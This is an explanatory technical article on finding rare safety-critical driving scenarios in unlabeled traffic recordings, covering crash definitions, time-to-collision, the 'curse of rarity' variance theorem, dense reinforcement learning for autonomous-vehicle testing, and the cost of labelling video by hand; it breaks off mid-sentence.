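# Finding safety-critical driving scenarios without labels: the curse of rarity and scoring by prediction error

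## Driving data, scenarios and safety-critical events

Safety-critical scenario detection is the search through recorded traffic for the rare moments in which road users crashed, nearly crashed, or would have crashed if nobody had braked or swerved. Developers of autonomous vehicles want these moments as test material. They have enormous amounts of recorded ordinary driving, but most of it has no labels showing where the dangerous moments are. One approach is to train a model on the unlabeled recordings to forecast how each vehicle will move over the next few seconds, then inspect the stretches where the forecast was badly wrong. How well this can work depends on what the recordings contain and on what counts as dangerous, which crash researchers disagree about.

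### What the recordings contain

Naturalistic driving data are recordings of ordinary, unstaged driving on public roads. *Naturalistic driving studies* (2018), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), applies the term to studies that recruit drivers, fit their vehicles with unobtrusive instruments and let them drive as they normally would, usually for at least several weeks. Autonomous vehicle engineers apply it more broadly to any unstaged traffic, including traffic filmed by cameras overlooking the road.

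The largest study with recruited drivers is from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) in the United States. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports that it followed about 3,400 drivers from six sites between 2010 and 2013. Cameras filmed the driver's face and hands and the road ahead and behind. Each car also had a forward radar and accelerometers, and its own network supplied speed, brake and accelerator position. The study produced 5.5 million usable trip files and about two petabytes of data. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who built the public data set *SynSHRP2* from the study's crashes and near-crashes, also list lane width and the distance to the line on either side among the study's measurements. They put the cost of collecting, storing and managing all the data at about $155 million.

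An instrumented car, however, records events from only one vehicle's viewpoint. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Researcher Dictionary for Safety Critical Event Video Reduction Data* (2015), the manual for the people who code the SHRP 2 video, cautions that coders can often learn very little about what the other drivers were doing.

Recordings from above have the opposite strengths. NGSIM US101, a public set of vehicle tracks (each vehicle's positions over time) from a 640-metre stretch of freeway in Los Angeles, gives the position, speed, acceleration and lane of every vehicle ten times a second, but it doesn't show drivers' faces or the view from the cabin. Autonomous vehicles are another source because they already carry sensors. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) used Waymo vehicles' recordings of the cars around them.

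A forecasting model needs inputs of a fixed size, so researchers cut the tracks into scenes, each covering a few seconds of movement by all nearby road users. Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) did this with the NGSIM tracks in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*. They chose one vehicle as the centre, the "ego" vehicle, took five seconds of its track and added up to six neighbours, one ahead and one behind in its own lane and in each adjacent lane. For each vehicle they kept the speed and two coordinates measured relative to the ego vehicle. A scene is therefore 50 time steps by 7 vehicles by 3 values, or 1,050 numbers. They discarded any scene in which a vehicle stood still throughout or jumped more than 10 metres between frames. Such a jump would mean a speed of over 360 km/h, so it is almost certainly a tracking error.

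When the times of events are already known, recordings can be cut around them. For *ScVLM* (2024), a model that describes driving events from video, researchers centred each five-second clip on the logged moment of impact and matched it with a clip of normal driving from earlier in the same trip. Without such timestamps, the cuts can't be placed around events, and a braking manoeuvre may be split between two scenes.

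### Crashes, near-crashes and what lies between

Hankey and co-workers defined a crash in SHRP 2 as any contact between the instrumented vehicle and an object, at any speed, that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy. Their definition also includes unplanned departures from the road in which at least one tyre leaves the surface. The four severity levels range from crashes with an injury, a rollover or an airbag deployment down to a tyre clipping the kerb in a tight turn. The ISO vocabulary excludes contact with kerbs low enough for the vehicle to clear, and counts a lone vehicle leaving the road as a crash only under stricter conditions, such as all four tyres going off. Clipping a low kerb therefore counts as a crash only under the SHRP 2 definition, and crash counts are hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

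Near-crashes are harder to define than crashes. In *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, McClafferty and Walker (2024) set four conditions: no crash happened, nobody planned the conflict, at least one party had to take evasive action, and that action had to be rapid. Drivers often start to react two seconds or less before the potential impact, but the definition does not make this an absolute threshold.

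ISO puts the same thought into a ratio, which it calls urgency:

$$\text{urgency} = \frac{d_{\text{req}}}{d_{\text{max}}}$$

Urgency is the deceleration a driver needs at a given instant to avoid the crash, divided by the greatest deceleration the vehicle can achieve on that road. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres away, it must brake at $20^2/(2 \times 40) = 5$ m/s² to stop in time. If the road is dry and allows 8 m/s², the urgency is about 0.6. If the road is wet and allows only 5 m/s², the urgency is 1, and this is the last instant at which braking alone can prevent the crash. A near-crash is a conflict in which the urgency comes close to 1. The vocabulary doesn't define how close, so the person watching the video has to judge whether the urgency was outside the normal range.

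Such judgements differ a good deal between raters. McClafferty and Walker had three experienced raters grade the severity of 76 near-crashes on a four-step scale, with almost no guidance, and all three gave the same grade to only 22% of them. In one case where they disagreed, an oncoming car strayed slightly over the line and the driver swerved a little. One rater gave it the lowest severity, another the highest, and the third one step below the highest.

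The definition of the umbrella term "safety-critical event" varies too. Hankey and colleagues use it only for crashes and near-crashes. ISO's definition also includes "proximity conflicts", where two parties come very close without ever being on a crash course. *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, from the British transport research laboratory TRL, lists "safety critical event" as a separate category alongside collision and near-collision. A workable compromise is to define the term as a crash, a near-crash, or a situation that would become one without evasive action.

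These definitions are hard to apply to tracks because they depend on intention. ISO gives the example of a conflict in which a distracted driver fails to notice a cyclist crossing ahead, and the cyclist just clears the car's path. If the driver and cyclist have seen each other and the driver deliberately passes close behind, there is no conflict, even though the positions and speeds could be identical.

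Dinparastdjadid and colleagues quote an older definition, from 1980, in which Glauz and Migletz describe a traffic conflict as an event where one road user performs "some atypical or unusual action" that puts another in jeopardy. This makes unexpectedness part of danger, which is encouraging for a method that works by forecasting, but the unusual action counts only if it endangers someone.

Researchers use near-crashes as surrogates for crashes because there are more of them. *SynSHRP2*, for example, contains 1,874 crashes and 6,924 near-crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), which uses manual severity ratings of 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes, finds fairly good support for this practice for events of high and moderate severity, but leaves the most extreme crashes to further research. A dataset with many near-crashes may therefore still be a poor guide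 to the worst outcomes.

"Edge case" is a looser term for a rare situation that a system's designers may not have planned for. Lyu and colleagues use it interchangeably with "corner case" to mean a rare situation that is also safety-critical. In everyday engineering use, an edge case can be harmless, such as a horse-drawn carriage on a quiet road.

### Surrogate safety measures

If crashes are scarce and human judgement is expensive, one can instead compute a surrogate safety measure, a quantity calculated from positions and speeds that stands in for crash risk. Road safety researchers wanted such a measure for a separate reason. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes waiting for crashes before diagnosing a road as "intrinsically reactive".

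The best known is time-to-collision, or TTC, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For one car following another in the same lane,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{follower}} - v_{\text{leader}}}$$

where the gap runs from the front bumper of the follower to the rear bumper of the leader. If the gap is 15 metres and the follower is 10 m/s faster, the TTC is 1.5 seconds, a value that several researchers have used as the threshold for a serious conflict. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the minimum braking rate that would prevent the collision, here $10^2/(2 \times 15)$, or about 3.3 m/s², if the leader holds its speed. Where paths cross, analysts often use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the crossing zone and the next one entering it.

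TTC takes little compute, needs no training data, and anyone can check it by hand. Its faults come from its simplifying assumptions. Suppose two cars travel side by side at 30 m/s, one metre apart, and each drifts towards the other at 0.25 m/s. They will touch in two seconds. TTC misses this collision because neither car is following the other and their speeds along the road are equal, so the formula divides by zero.

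The assumption of constant speed is a second weakness. Suppose one car follows another at 30 m/s with a gap of 10 metres. Their speeds match, so the TTC is again infinite. If the leader brakes hard and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, the follower travels 30 metres before it starts braking, three times the gap, and hits the leader. Most drivers would call this tailgating and consider it dangerous well before either car braked.

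*Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) used simulations to measure the error from calculating time-to-collision (TTC) in one dimension. Compared with a three-dimensional version, the conventional TTC could be off by 300% for values above 1.5 seconds and by about 20% below that. The error is smaller for the most dangerous events, but 20% is still enough to move many events across a fixed threshold in either direction.

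Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, mention a two-dimensional version of time to collision (TTC) that includes sideways movement and would catch the drifting cars. They still consider such measures unreliable when road users accelerate, steer or respond to several vehicles at once, and, like some other researchers, they train models to score risk instead. Lyu and colleagues object mainly that TTC covers only two road users at a time. A driver may brake because of one car and be unable to swerve because of another, and no pairwise measure captures that combination. TTC also doesn't measure how severe a collision would be, so a pedestrian two seconds from a bicycle has the same TTC as a pedestrian two seconds from a lorry.

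### Finding critical scenes and generating them

Testers need dangerous situations partly because regulators expect them. The European Union requires manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios". In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which include a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft guidance on those rules, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, covers performance in nominal, critical and failure situations, so a manufacturer that has only uneventful driving data has covered only the nominal ones.

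A scenario is a traffic situation described so that a vehicle can be tested on it, such as a car cutting in from the right at a stated gap and speed. A scene is only a piece of recording, and someone has to turn it into a scenario. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) gives a method for evaluating scenarios and a procedure for extending them into test cases. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a methodological document from the French transport ministry, describes the aim as covering the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations.

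Teams can find critical scenarios in recordings or generate them in simulation, and many combine the two. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes how algorithms flagged candidate events in SHRP 2 recordings and experts then watched the video to decide whether a crash or near-crash had occurred. To generate scenarios, teams can, for instance, train simulated drivers to cut in or brake abruptly until the vehicle under test fails. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses a program called CrashSim to turn ordinary scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving recordings, into nuCrash, a large set of crashes and near-crashes.

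Generating scenarios avoids the shortage of recorded critical events and can produce a hundred variants of the same cut-in, but it is hard to know whether the results resemble real driving. Shi and colleagues point out that a simulated critical event has many parameters to set correctly, and that synthetic data may not cover the variety of real driving. A recorded near-crash shows how people actually behaved, including how they avoided a crash. However, a search can only find events that were recorded, and a recording of six hundred metres of freeway will not contain a child running out between parked cars. The search is also hard because critical events are so scarce, a problem researchers call the "curse of rarity".

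### Learning with and without labels

A label is a human judgement attached to a recording, such as "near-crash" or "normal". In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples how to label new cases. Shi and colleagues cite a supervised crash detector whose developers used 59,997 stretches of normal driving, 1,820 crashes and 6,848 near-crashes. In unsupervised learning, the data has no labels. The model learns regularities in the data, and cases that fit them poorly stand out. A predictor, meaning a model that forecasts the movements of road users from their recent past, fits this definition imperfectly because it is trained to match a correct answer, which is where each vehicle went next. But that answer is already in the recording, so no one has to decide whether the moment was dangerous.

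The residual is the difference between what the predictor forecast and what happened. If the predictor has learned ordinary driving, large residuals should mark moments when somebody did something unusual. A person or a second program can then check those moments for danger.

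## The curse of rarity

Ordinary traffic contains very few dangerous moments, so anyone who checks flagged moments for danger has few to find. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the crash rate of average drivers in the United States at about $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ per mile, or one crash every 530,000 miles. At 60 miles an hour, a five-second scene covers a twelfth of a mile, so roughly one scene in six million would contain a crash. Near-crashes are more common, but still so rare that even an accurate detector would flag mostly harmless scenes.

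Liu and Feng, then engineers at the University of Michigan, called this the "curse of rarity" and tried to state it mathematically. They published a shorter, somewhat revised version in *Nature Communications* two years later.

### Why "long tail" is a poor name for it

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that learning about safety-critical events is hard because the events are very improbable and occur in a space of very many variables, so most of the available data carry almost no information about them. Engineers usually talk instead about the "long tail" of driving, picturing a curve of situations sorted by frequency, with everyday ones at the tall end and stranger ones in the tail. Liu and Feng object that people use the phrase without defining it, and that it doesn't matter whether the curve has a long tail.

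Rare events are harder to find when they depend on many variables. Sorting a million trips by deceleration is enough to find the hardest braking. But danger usually depends on a combination of circumstances, such as a pedestrian stepping out just as a van blocks the view on a wet road, so there is no single variable to sort by. Each freeway scene that Lyu and colleagues cut from the Los Angeles recordings takes 1,050 numbers to describe, even without the weather and the layout of the road.

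Part of this problem has an older name, the "curse of dimensionality", which Richard Bellman coined. If each variable can take ten values, two variables give 100 combinations and 1,050 variables give $10^{1050}$, so any real data set covers almost none of them. Deep learning copes with this surprisingly well, as its success at the board game Go shows. Statisticians have long had methods for estimating the probability of rare events, such as the failure of a spacecraft's computer. Liu and Feng argue that neither approach works when there are many variables and the events are rare, because the statistical methods can become too noisy to use as the number of variables grows, and deep networks need examples that rare events don't supply.

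Liu and Feng illustrate the scale of the problem with perception, the part of an autonomous vehicle that recognises objects. Some machine learning methods compensate for unbalanced data, for example by showing the model its few rare examples more often. Liu and Feng say these methods usually handle fewer than a thousand common examples for each rare one, while the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one. Repeating examples can't close that gap because it adds no new crashes. The data for the supervised crash detector described earlier had about 33 stretches of normal driving for every crash, but only because somebody had already found the crashes.

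A driving system that mistakes a cyclist for a signpost in one camera frame may do no harm, because it corrects the mistake in the next frame. A run of such mistakes is dangerous, but it is much less likely than a single one and so appears even less often in the training data.

### Counting the miles

The crash rate above comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), the paper researchers usually cite on how far a vehicle would have to drive to prove itself safe. The basic calculation is short. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If an autonomous fleet had exactly the same rate, its chance of covering $m$ miles without a fatal crash would be

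$$e^{-m/10^8}$$

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have less than a 5% chance of driving about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet would therefore need to drive that far without a death before anyone could say with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. If the fleet caused only 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, reaching the same confidence would take around 100 billion miles, even if the number of deaths came out exactly as expected.

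In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Schneier takes Kalra and Paddock's argument to mean that side-by-side comparisons with human drivers won't be enough and that other measures are necessary. Developers also keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are weak evidence about a new one.

Real fleets had driven far fewer miles than these figures when the Michigan group began publishing on the problem. University of Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) cites a Bloomberg article saying that Waymo's vehicles had driven 20 million miles over the previous decade and would need another 25 times as many. Fleets have grown since, but at the human rate even 200 million miles would include only about two fatal crashes, but nearly 400 crashes of all kinds. A company can therefore compare overall crash rates long before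 it can say much about deaths.

Better driving makes the shortage worse. If a developer cuts a vehicle's crash rate to a tenth, the fleet must drive ten times as far to record the same number of crashes, which the developer would use to make the next improvement. In 2022, Liu and Feng thought autonomous vehicles were well behind human drivers because the best test vehicles needed a human to take over about once every 50,000 miles. That comparison is weak, since most takeovers would not have ended in a crash. As of July 2026, University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* describes autonomous vehicles as safer than human drivers in most routine driving. This makes the 2022 paper's premise outdated but strengthens the argument about rarity.

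### The theorem

Liu and Feng's mathematical claim concerns how neural networks learn. At each training step, a program takes a batch of data and computes a gradient for each item, which is the direction in which the network's parameters should change to improve the result. The program then averages the gradients over the batch and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Variance measures how much this average changes from batch to batch. If it changes too much, the parameters keep shifting without improving the network.

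Let $Y$ be one component of the gradient from a randomly drawn item $X$. Call the set of normal items $A$ and the set of critical items $B$, and let $p$ be the probability that an item is critical. One can estimate the average gradient from all the data, or set the contribution of every normal item to zero:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \qquad\qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \, \mathbb{I}_B(X_i)$$

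The indicator $\mathbb{I}_B$ equals 1 for a critical item and 0 for a normal one. Both formulas divide by $n$, the total number of items drawn, including the normal ones that the second formula otherwise leaves out.

Theorem 1 needs two assumptions. The first is that normal data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, $E[Y\,\mathbb{I}_A] = 0$, though individual items may have nonzero gradients that cancel. Then both estimates have the same expected value, and the variance of the critical-only estimate is never larger than that of the all-data estimate. The second assumption is that the squared gradient is unrelated to whether an item is critical, $E[Y^2\,\mathbb{I}_B] = p\,E[Y^2]$. Under both assumptions, using all the data gives at least $1/p$ times the variance of using only critical data.

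The proof takes a few lines. Write $\mu$ for the true average gradient. For a single item, the variance using all data is $E[Y^2] - \mu^2$. The variance using critical data only is $E[Y^2\,\mathbb{I}_B] - \mu^2$, which the second assumption turns into $p\,E[Y^2] - \mu^2$. Since $p$ is at most 1, subtracting $\mu^2$ takes away at least as much as subtracting $p\mu^2$, so

$$p\,E[Y^2] - \mu^2 \;\le\; p\left(E[Y^2] - \mu^2\right)$$

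The right-hand side is $p$ times the variance using all data. Averaging over a batch divides both variances by $n$, so their ratio stays the same.

Suppose one item in a hundred is critical, so that $p = 0.01$. Let the gradient be 1 on every critical item, and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability on every normal one. The true average is 0.01, because the normal items cancel. The squared gradient is always 1, so the variance using all data is $1 - 0.01^2 = 0.9999$. If only critical items contribute, the contribution is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is $0.01 - 0.01^2 = 0.0099$. The ratio of the two variances is 101, just above the theorem's lower bound of 100.

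The table expresses this gap as an amount of data. For the same made-up gradients, it shows how many items one must draw before the standard error of the estimate falls to a tenth of the true value.

| Share of critical items | Draws needed using all data | Draws needed using critical data only | Critical items among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | 9,900 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | 99,900 | about 100 |
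| 1 in a million | 100 trillion | 100 million | about 100 |

About a hundred critical items are enough in every row, if we already know which ones they are. But finding them still means going through 100 million items. Ignoring the normal data therefore removes the noise but doesn't make critical events more frequent.

Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing "exponentially" with rarity because they define rarity on a log scale, as $r = -\log_{10} p$. An event with probability one in a thousand has a rarity of 3, and one with probability one in a million has a rarity of 6. The factor in the theorem is $10^r$, which equals $1/p$, and the 2022 version of the paper writes it that way. If critical events become ten times rarer, the guaranteed factor becomes only ten times larger.

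The theorem also concerns a ratio, which can grow even if the noise doesn't. In the example, the variance using all data stays close to 1 however rare the critical items are, while the true gradient shrinks from 0.01 to 0.000001 between the first and last rows of the table and becomes tiny compared with the noise. Liu and Feng say that the variance grows only if the critical-only variance doesn't shrink exponentially as events get rarer. Under their second assumption, however, the critical-only variance has to shrink in proportion to $p$ or faster unless the gradients get larger. Their 2022 remark about a poor signal-to-noise ratio describes the difficulty better than "exploding variance" does.

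### How far the assumptions hold

Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly in practice. But even a very small deviation from the first can cause trouble, because normal items are so numerous. In the example with one critical item in a hundred, suppose the gradient on normal items averages 0.01 instead of 0. Normal data then contribute $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$ to the overall gradient, almost as much as the 0.01 from critical data, so discarding them loses about half of what the network should learn. With one critical item in a million, an average of one millionth on the normal items would have the same effect.

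Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the network is learning. Liu and Feng's main example is a network that controls other cars in a simulator and learns to provoke crashes with the vehicle under test. It learns nothing from long stretches of empty road. But a network learning to drive needs ordinary data to learn to keep its lane. The assumption is false for a predictor of ordinary traffic, which has to learn normal driving, so the rarity of critical events is an advantage there.

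The second assumption fits the beginning of training best. Liu and Feng argue that a network starts with random parameters, so its gradients are about as large on normal items as on critical ones. Later the network should get good at the common cases, and its gradients there should shrink. If the gradients on normal items in the example fall to $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, the variance using all data drops to 0.0198, only twice the critical-only figure. Much of the factor of 101 may therefore apply only early in training. High variance at that stage can still do damage if it keeps the network from reaching the later stage, where the variance is lower.

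A larger difficulty is that the remedy is circular, because training only on critical data requires already knowing which data are critical, and that was the original problem. Liu and Feng acknowledge that the rare events are hard to define and identify. They explain in their 2022 paper that collecting crashes isn't enough, because a vehicle learning to avoid crashes also needs near misses in which it succeeded, so that it gets rewards as well as penalties. Not all of a recorded crash is critical, either. The ten seconds of steady driving before another car swerves may contain nothing useful, so one has to identify the critical moments within an event as well as the event itself.

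### Dense reinforcement learning

A simulator avoids this circularity because it tracks every vehicle's position and speed, so it can calculate which moments are critical. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* to train simulated traffic that tests an autonomous vehicle. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward. When only crashes are rewarded, almost every attempt earns nothing.

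The "dense" version drops the uncritical moments and joins the remaining ones as if they were consecutive. In theory, a moment is uncritical if nothing the surrounding cars do then would change the expected outcome. In practice, the researchers chose which moments to keep using a deliberately high estimate of the vehicle's chance of crashing within, for instance, the next second.

Their first experiment compared the dense method with the same algorithm trained on all the data. A network controlled the eight cars nearest to the autonomous vehicle over 400 metres of three-lane highway. Every tenth of a second, it chose one of 33 actions for each car, either a lane change or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. It received 20 points if the autonomous vehicle crashed and nothing otherwise. The dense method discarded 80.5% of the complete runs and 99.3% of all time steps. It learned to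 cause crashes, while the algorithm trained on all the data made no progress. In one crash, the autonomous vehicle swerved away from a car cutting in and hit another in the next lane. The researchers also say that the method removes around 99.3% of the variance, but they deduce that figure from a version of the theorem that uses its second assumption, so the learning curves are better evidence.

Provoking crashes doesn't reveal how often a vehicle would crash on a real road, since a simulator full of reckless drivers exaggerates the risk. Feng and colleagues corrected for this with importance sampling, which gives each crash a weight:

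$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of the events in natural traffic}}{\text{probability of the same events in the test traffic}}$$

If drivers naturally make a dangerous move once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulator makes it once in 100, a resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash. The network had to learn when one of the surrounding cars should make such a move, and with what probability, so that the estimate converged as quickly as possible. The other cars followed models of natural driving that the researchers had built from large naturalistic driving datasets.

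In simulations of 400-metre runs on a two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with natural traffic, which corresponds to about 30 crashes. With the trained traffic, it took 91,000 runs on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a simulated German roundabout and about 940-fold for 25-kilometre trips.

The longer trips also show how much rarity depends on whether one counts trips or time steps. On the three-lane highway, 92% of the 400-metre runs contained no critical moment, compared with 9% of the 25-kilometre runs. In both cases, more than 99.6% of the time steps were uncritical. Sorting whole trips into dangerous and safe is therefore a very different problem from finding the dangerous second within a trip.

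The researchers then drove a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks in Michigan. The crash estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where natural traffic would have needed more than 20 million. The claim that the method is up to 100,000 times faster comes from these results. But the researchers used simplified models of other drivers' behavior for the track tests, because the full models would still have required around 10,000 laps. The speedup in simulation, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times, is a safer figure. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the experiment did not test whether it could have seen them.

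The method covers moving vehicles and the shape of the road, but leaves weather to later work. Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles* adds that it is unclear how far national testing authorities will accept such results in place of real-world tests. Simulators also rely on a stand-in model to predict how the vehicle under test will react, and the prediction may be wrong. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense learning to this problem, concentrating on situations where the stand-in model and the actual vehicle differ most in safety.

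### Learning from near misses

The 2023 work made testing faster. In July 2026, University of Michigan Engineering announced another Michigan-led study, which applied the idea to training the autonomous vehicle itself. Henry Liu, who co-wrote the papers on rarity, describes a "seesaw problem" in which developers train the vehicle on simulated variations of a weakness, but another side of that weakness, or a new one, appears later. The researchers combined crashes with near misses in the training data instead of just adding more crashes, and report a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance in tests at Mcity, the university's test track.

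The announcement doesn't give the crash rates behind the 90%, so it is hard to tell how safe the vehicle was before or after. The reasoning fits the 2022 argument that a vehicle must learn from escapes as well as failures. Including near misses also makes critical examples less rare, since near misses occurred a thousand times more often than crashes in the simulated tests. If crashes make up one item in a million, adding a thousand times as many near misses raises the critical share to about one in a thousand, roughly where the ordinary methods for unbalanced data begin to work.

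*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes a similar recommendation based on Fisher information, which measures how much a set of observations reveals about an unknown quantity. Crashes are too rare to reveal much about crash probability on their own, so the paper proposes adding near misses to which a model assigns a crash probability above a threshold. This again requires a model that can already recognise danger. That requirement is manageable in a simulator but much harder to meet in recordings of real traffic, since even experienced raters often disagree about how severe a near-crash was.

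Liu and Feng mention one attempt to find rare events on real roads without knowing beforehand what they look like. In Tesla's "shadow mode", the driving software runs in the background while a person drives, and moments when the software would have acted differently from the driver become candidates for training data. Liu and Feng note that the literature contains no details of how it works. Such disagreements, like forecast errors, can be recorded automatically, but a person still has to judge whether the moment was dangerous.

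## Why labelling driving data by hand is impractical

If a person has to judge every suspicious moment anyway, it might seem simpler to have people label the recordings directly and train a detector on their labels. The argument that this is impractical has four premises:

1. Critical events are so rare that people would spend nearly all their viewing time on uneventful driving.
2. A classifier, meaning a model that sorts scenes into categories such as "near-crash" and "normal", needs many varied examples.
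3. Nobody can list every kind of danger in advance, so any instructions to the labellers will leave some out.
4. Labellers disagree about borderline cases.

Wasted viewing time is the easiest of these problems to measure, and it has also turned out to be the easiest to reduce.

### Hours of driving per event

In the early 2000s, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the 100-Car study, the first large-scale study to put instruments in cars mainly to collect naturalistic driving data. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) reports 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes in 47,383 hours of driving. That is one crash every 578 hours, one near-crash every 62 hours, and one event of either kind every 56 hours. A person who watched the recordings at normal speed for 40 hours a week would see, on average, fewer than one event a week. In 49 of the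 82 crashes the forces were low, as when a car ran over a kerb or hit a small animal. More forceful crashes happened only about once every 1,400 hours.

This calculation is less reliable when based on miles. Dingus and colleagues give the distance as 2,025,000 miles, but at their average speed of 29 miles an hour the cars would have covered only about 1.4 million. Depending on which distance is right, the cars crashed once every 17,000 to 25,000 miles, far more often than the one crash per 530,000 miles in Liu and Feng's figures. This is probably mainly because the cameras also recorded minor crashes that nobody reported to the police.

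SHRP 2 was about twenty times larger. It produced more than a million hours of video, according to *Overview*, an online summary of the study. The table uses one million hours, so its SHRP 2 figures are slightly too low.

| Recordings and count | Crashes | Near-crashes | Hours per crash | Hours per near-crash | Hours per event of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car, Dingus and colleagues | 82 | 761 | 578 | 62 | 56 |
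| SHRP 2, Hankey and colleagues | 1,549 | 2,705 | 650 | 370 | 235 |
| SHRP 2, Shi and colleagues | 1,874 | 6,924 | 530 | 140 | 115 |

The number of known SHRP 2 near-crashes more than doubled between the 2016 and 2025 counts, although the recordings were the same, so the hours per event depend partly on how hard people searched. Serious crashes are much rarer than the table suggests. Hankey and colleagues put only 112 crashes in their most severe category, or one for every 9,000 hours of video.

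Reviewers also can't watch driving video attentively all day. The Virginia Tech institute limited new reviewers to four hours a day, with a ten-minute break after each hour. At that rate, 100 reviewers working 250 days a year would need ten years to watch a million hours of video. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, they would cost $20 million. That is about an eighth of what SHRP 2 spent on its data, so "impractical" may be too strong a word for a one-off research project. Labelling by hand is less practical for a commercial fleet, which keeps recording new video. Keeping up with a thousand cars that each drive eight hours a day would take 2,000 reviewers working four hours a day.

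### Searching with triggers

Both teams found events mainly by using kinematic triggers, rules that flag a moment when the car's motion passes some threshold. Reviewers then watched the flagged clips, not all the footage. The SHRP 2 staff opened nearly every trip file, but only to check that the driver had agreed to take part.

The 100-Car triggers flagged sideways acceleration of at least 0.7 g (1 g is 9.8 m/s²) and braking or acceleration of at least 0.6 g, or at least 0.5 g if the time-to-collision with the vehicle ahead was four seconds or less. Another trigger flagged swerves, in which the car turned at least four degrees and back again within three seconds. Drivers could also press a button when something alarming happened.

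The researchers began with very loose thresholds and had reviewers mark each flagged clip as valid or invalid. They then gradually tightened the thresholds and counted how many valid clips they lost. They hoped to miss fewer than 10% of events with a false alarm rate below 30%. But many of their expectations came from studies of lorry drivers, and car drivers turned out to brake, accelerate and steer much less uniformly. The researchers accepted many false alarms so that they would miss few events. They could count a missed event only if their loosest thresholds had flagged it.

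Reviewers viewed more than 110,000 clips and accepted 10,548. Of those accepted, 830 were crashes or near-crashes with complete data, about one per 130 clips viewed. At 90 seconds per clip, viewing all 110,000 would take 2,750 hours, or 3.3 hours per crash or near-crash instead of 56. Describing the accepted events would take almost as long, since Dingus and colleagues expected a reviewer to describe about four an hour.

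In SHRP 2, the best trigger was braking at 0.65 g or more. Reviewers confirmed that 22% of the moments it flagged were crashes, near-crashes or milder conflicts. The figure was 15% for the drivers' button, 8% for braking at 0.3 g on a freeway, and 4% or less for every other trigger. The team ranked the flagged moments by how violent the motion was, started with the most violent, and viewed parts of about 6.7% of the trips.

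Triggers save most of the viewing time, but they only detect what the instrumented car does. Hankey and colleagues give the example of another vehicle almost hitting the car from the side. If the driver doesn't notice, or notices too late to react, the car keeps moving normally, and the event may never be found unless the driver presses the button afterwards. They expected that most of the crashes they had missed were minor, but were less confident about near-crashes, because a severe near-crash doesn't necessarily involve violent motion.

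A stricter filter saves reviewers more time but discards more real events. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* describes a classifier that screens swerve-like motions before anyone watches the video. It removed 42% of the invalid clips, but also 8% of the crashes and 19% of the near-crashes.

### Too few kinds of danger

Triggers look for signs of danger that somebody chose in advance, such as hard braking and swerving. A classifier trained on the resulting labels will get many examples of hard braking and few of the kinds of events the triggers miss. Collecting more hours of driving won't correct this if the same triggers are used to search them.

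Many of the events that people do find are also alike. Most of the crashes in the 100-Car study involved a car running off the road, a rear-end collision or a car reversing into something. Only two happened during a left turn across another vehicle's path, and only one during a lane change. A classifier can't learn much about lane-change crashes from one example. One driver accounted for 56 of the 761 near-crashes, so a classifier could partly learn that person's habits.

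Reviewers can mark anything that looks dangerous without a list of what to look for, but only in the clips they see, and someone still has to choose those clips. Rare examples also make training noisier, as Liu and Feng's variance theorem describes.

### Disagreement at the boundary

Dingus and colleagues tested 14 reviewers on whether clips contained valid events. On average the reviewers agreed with an expert 88.4% of the time, though one managed only 65% on the first test. The researchers also calculated kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

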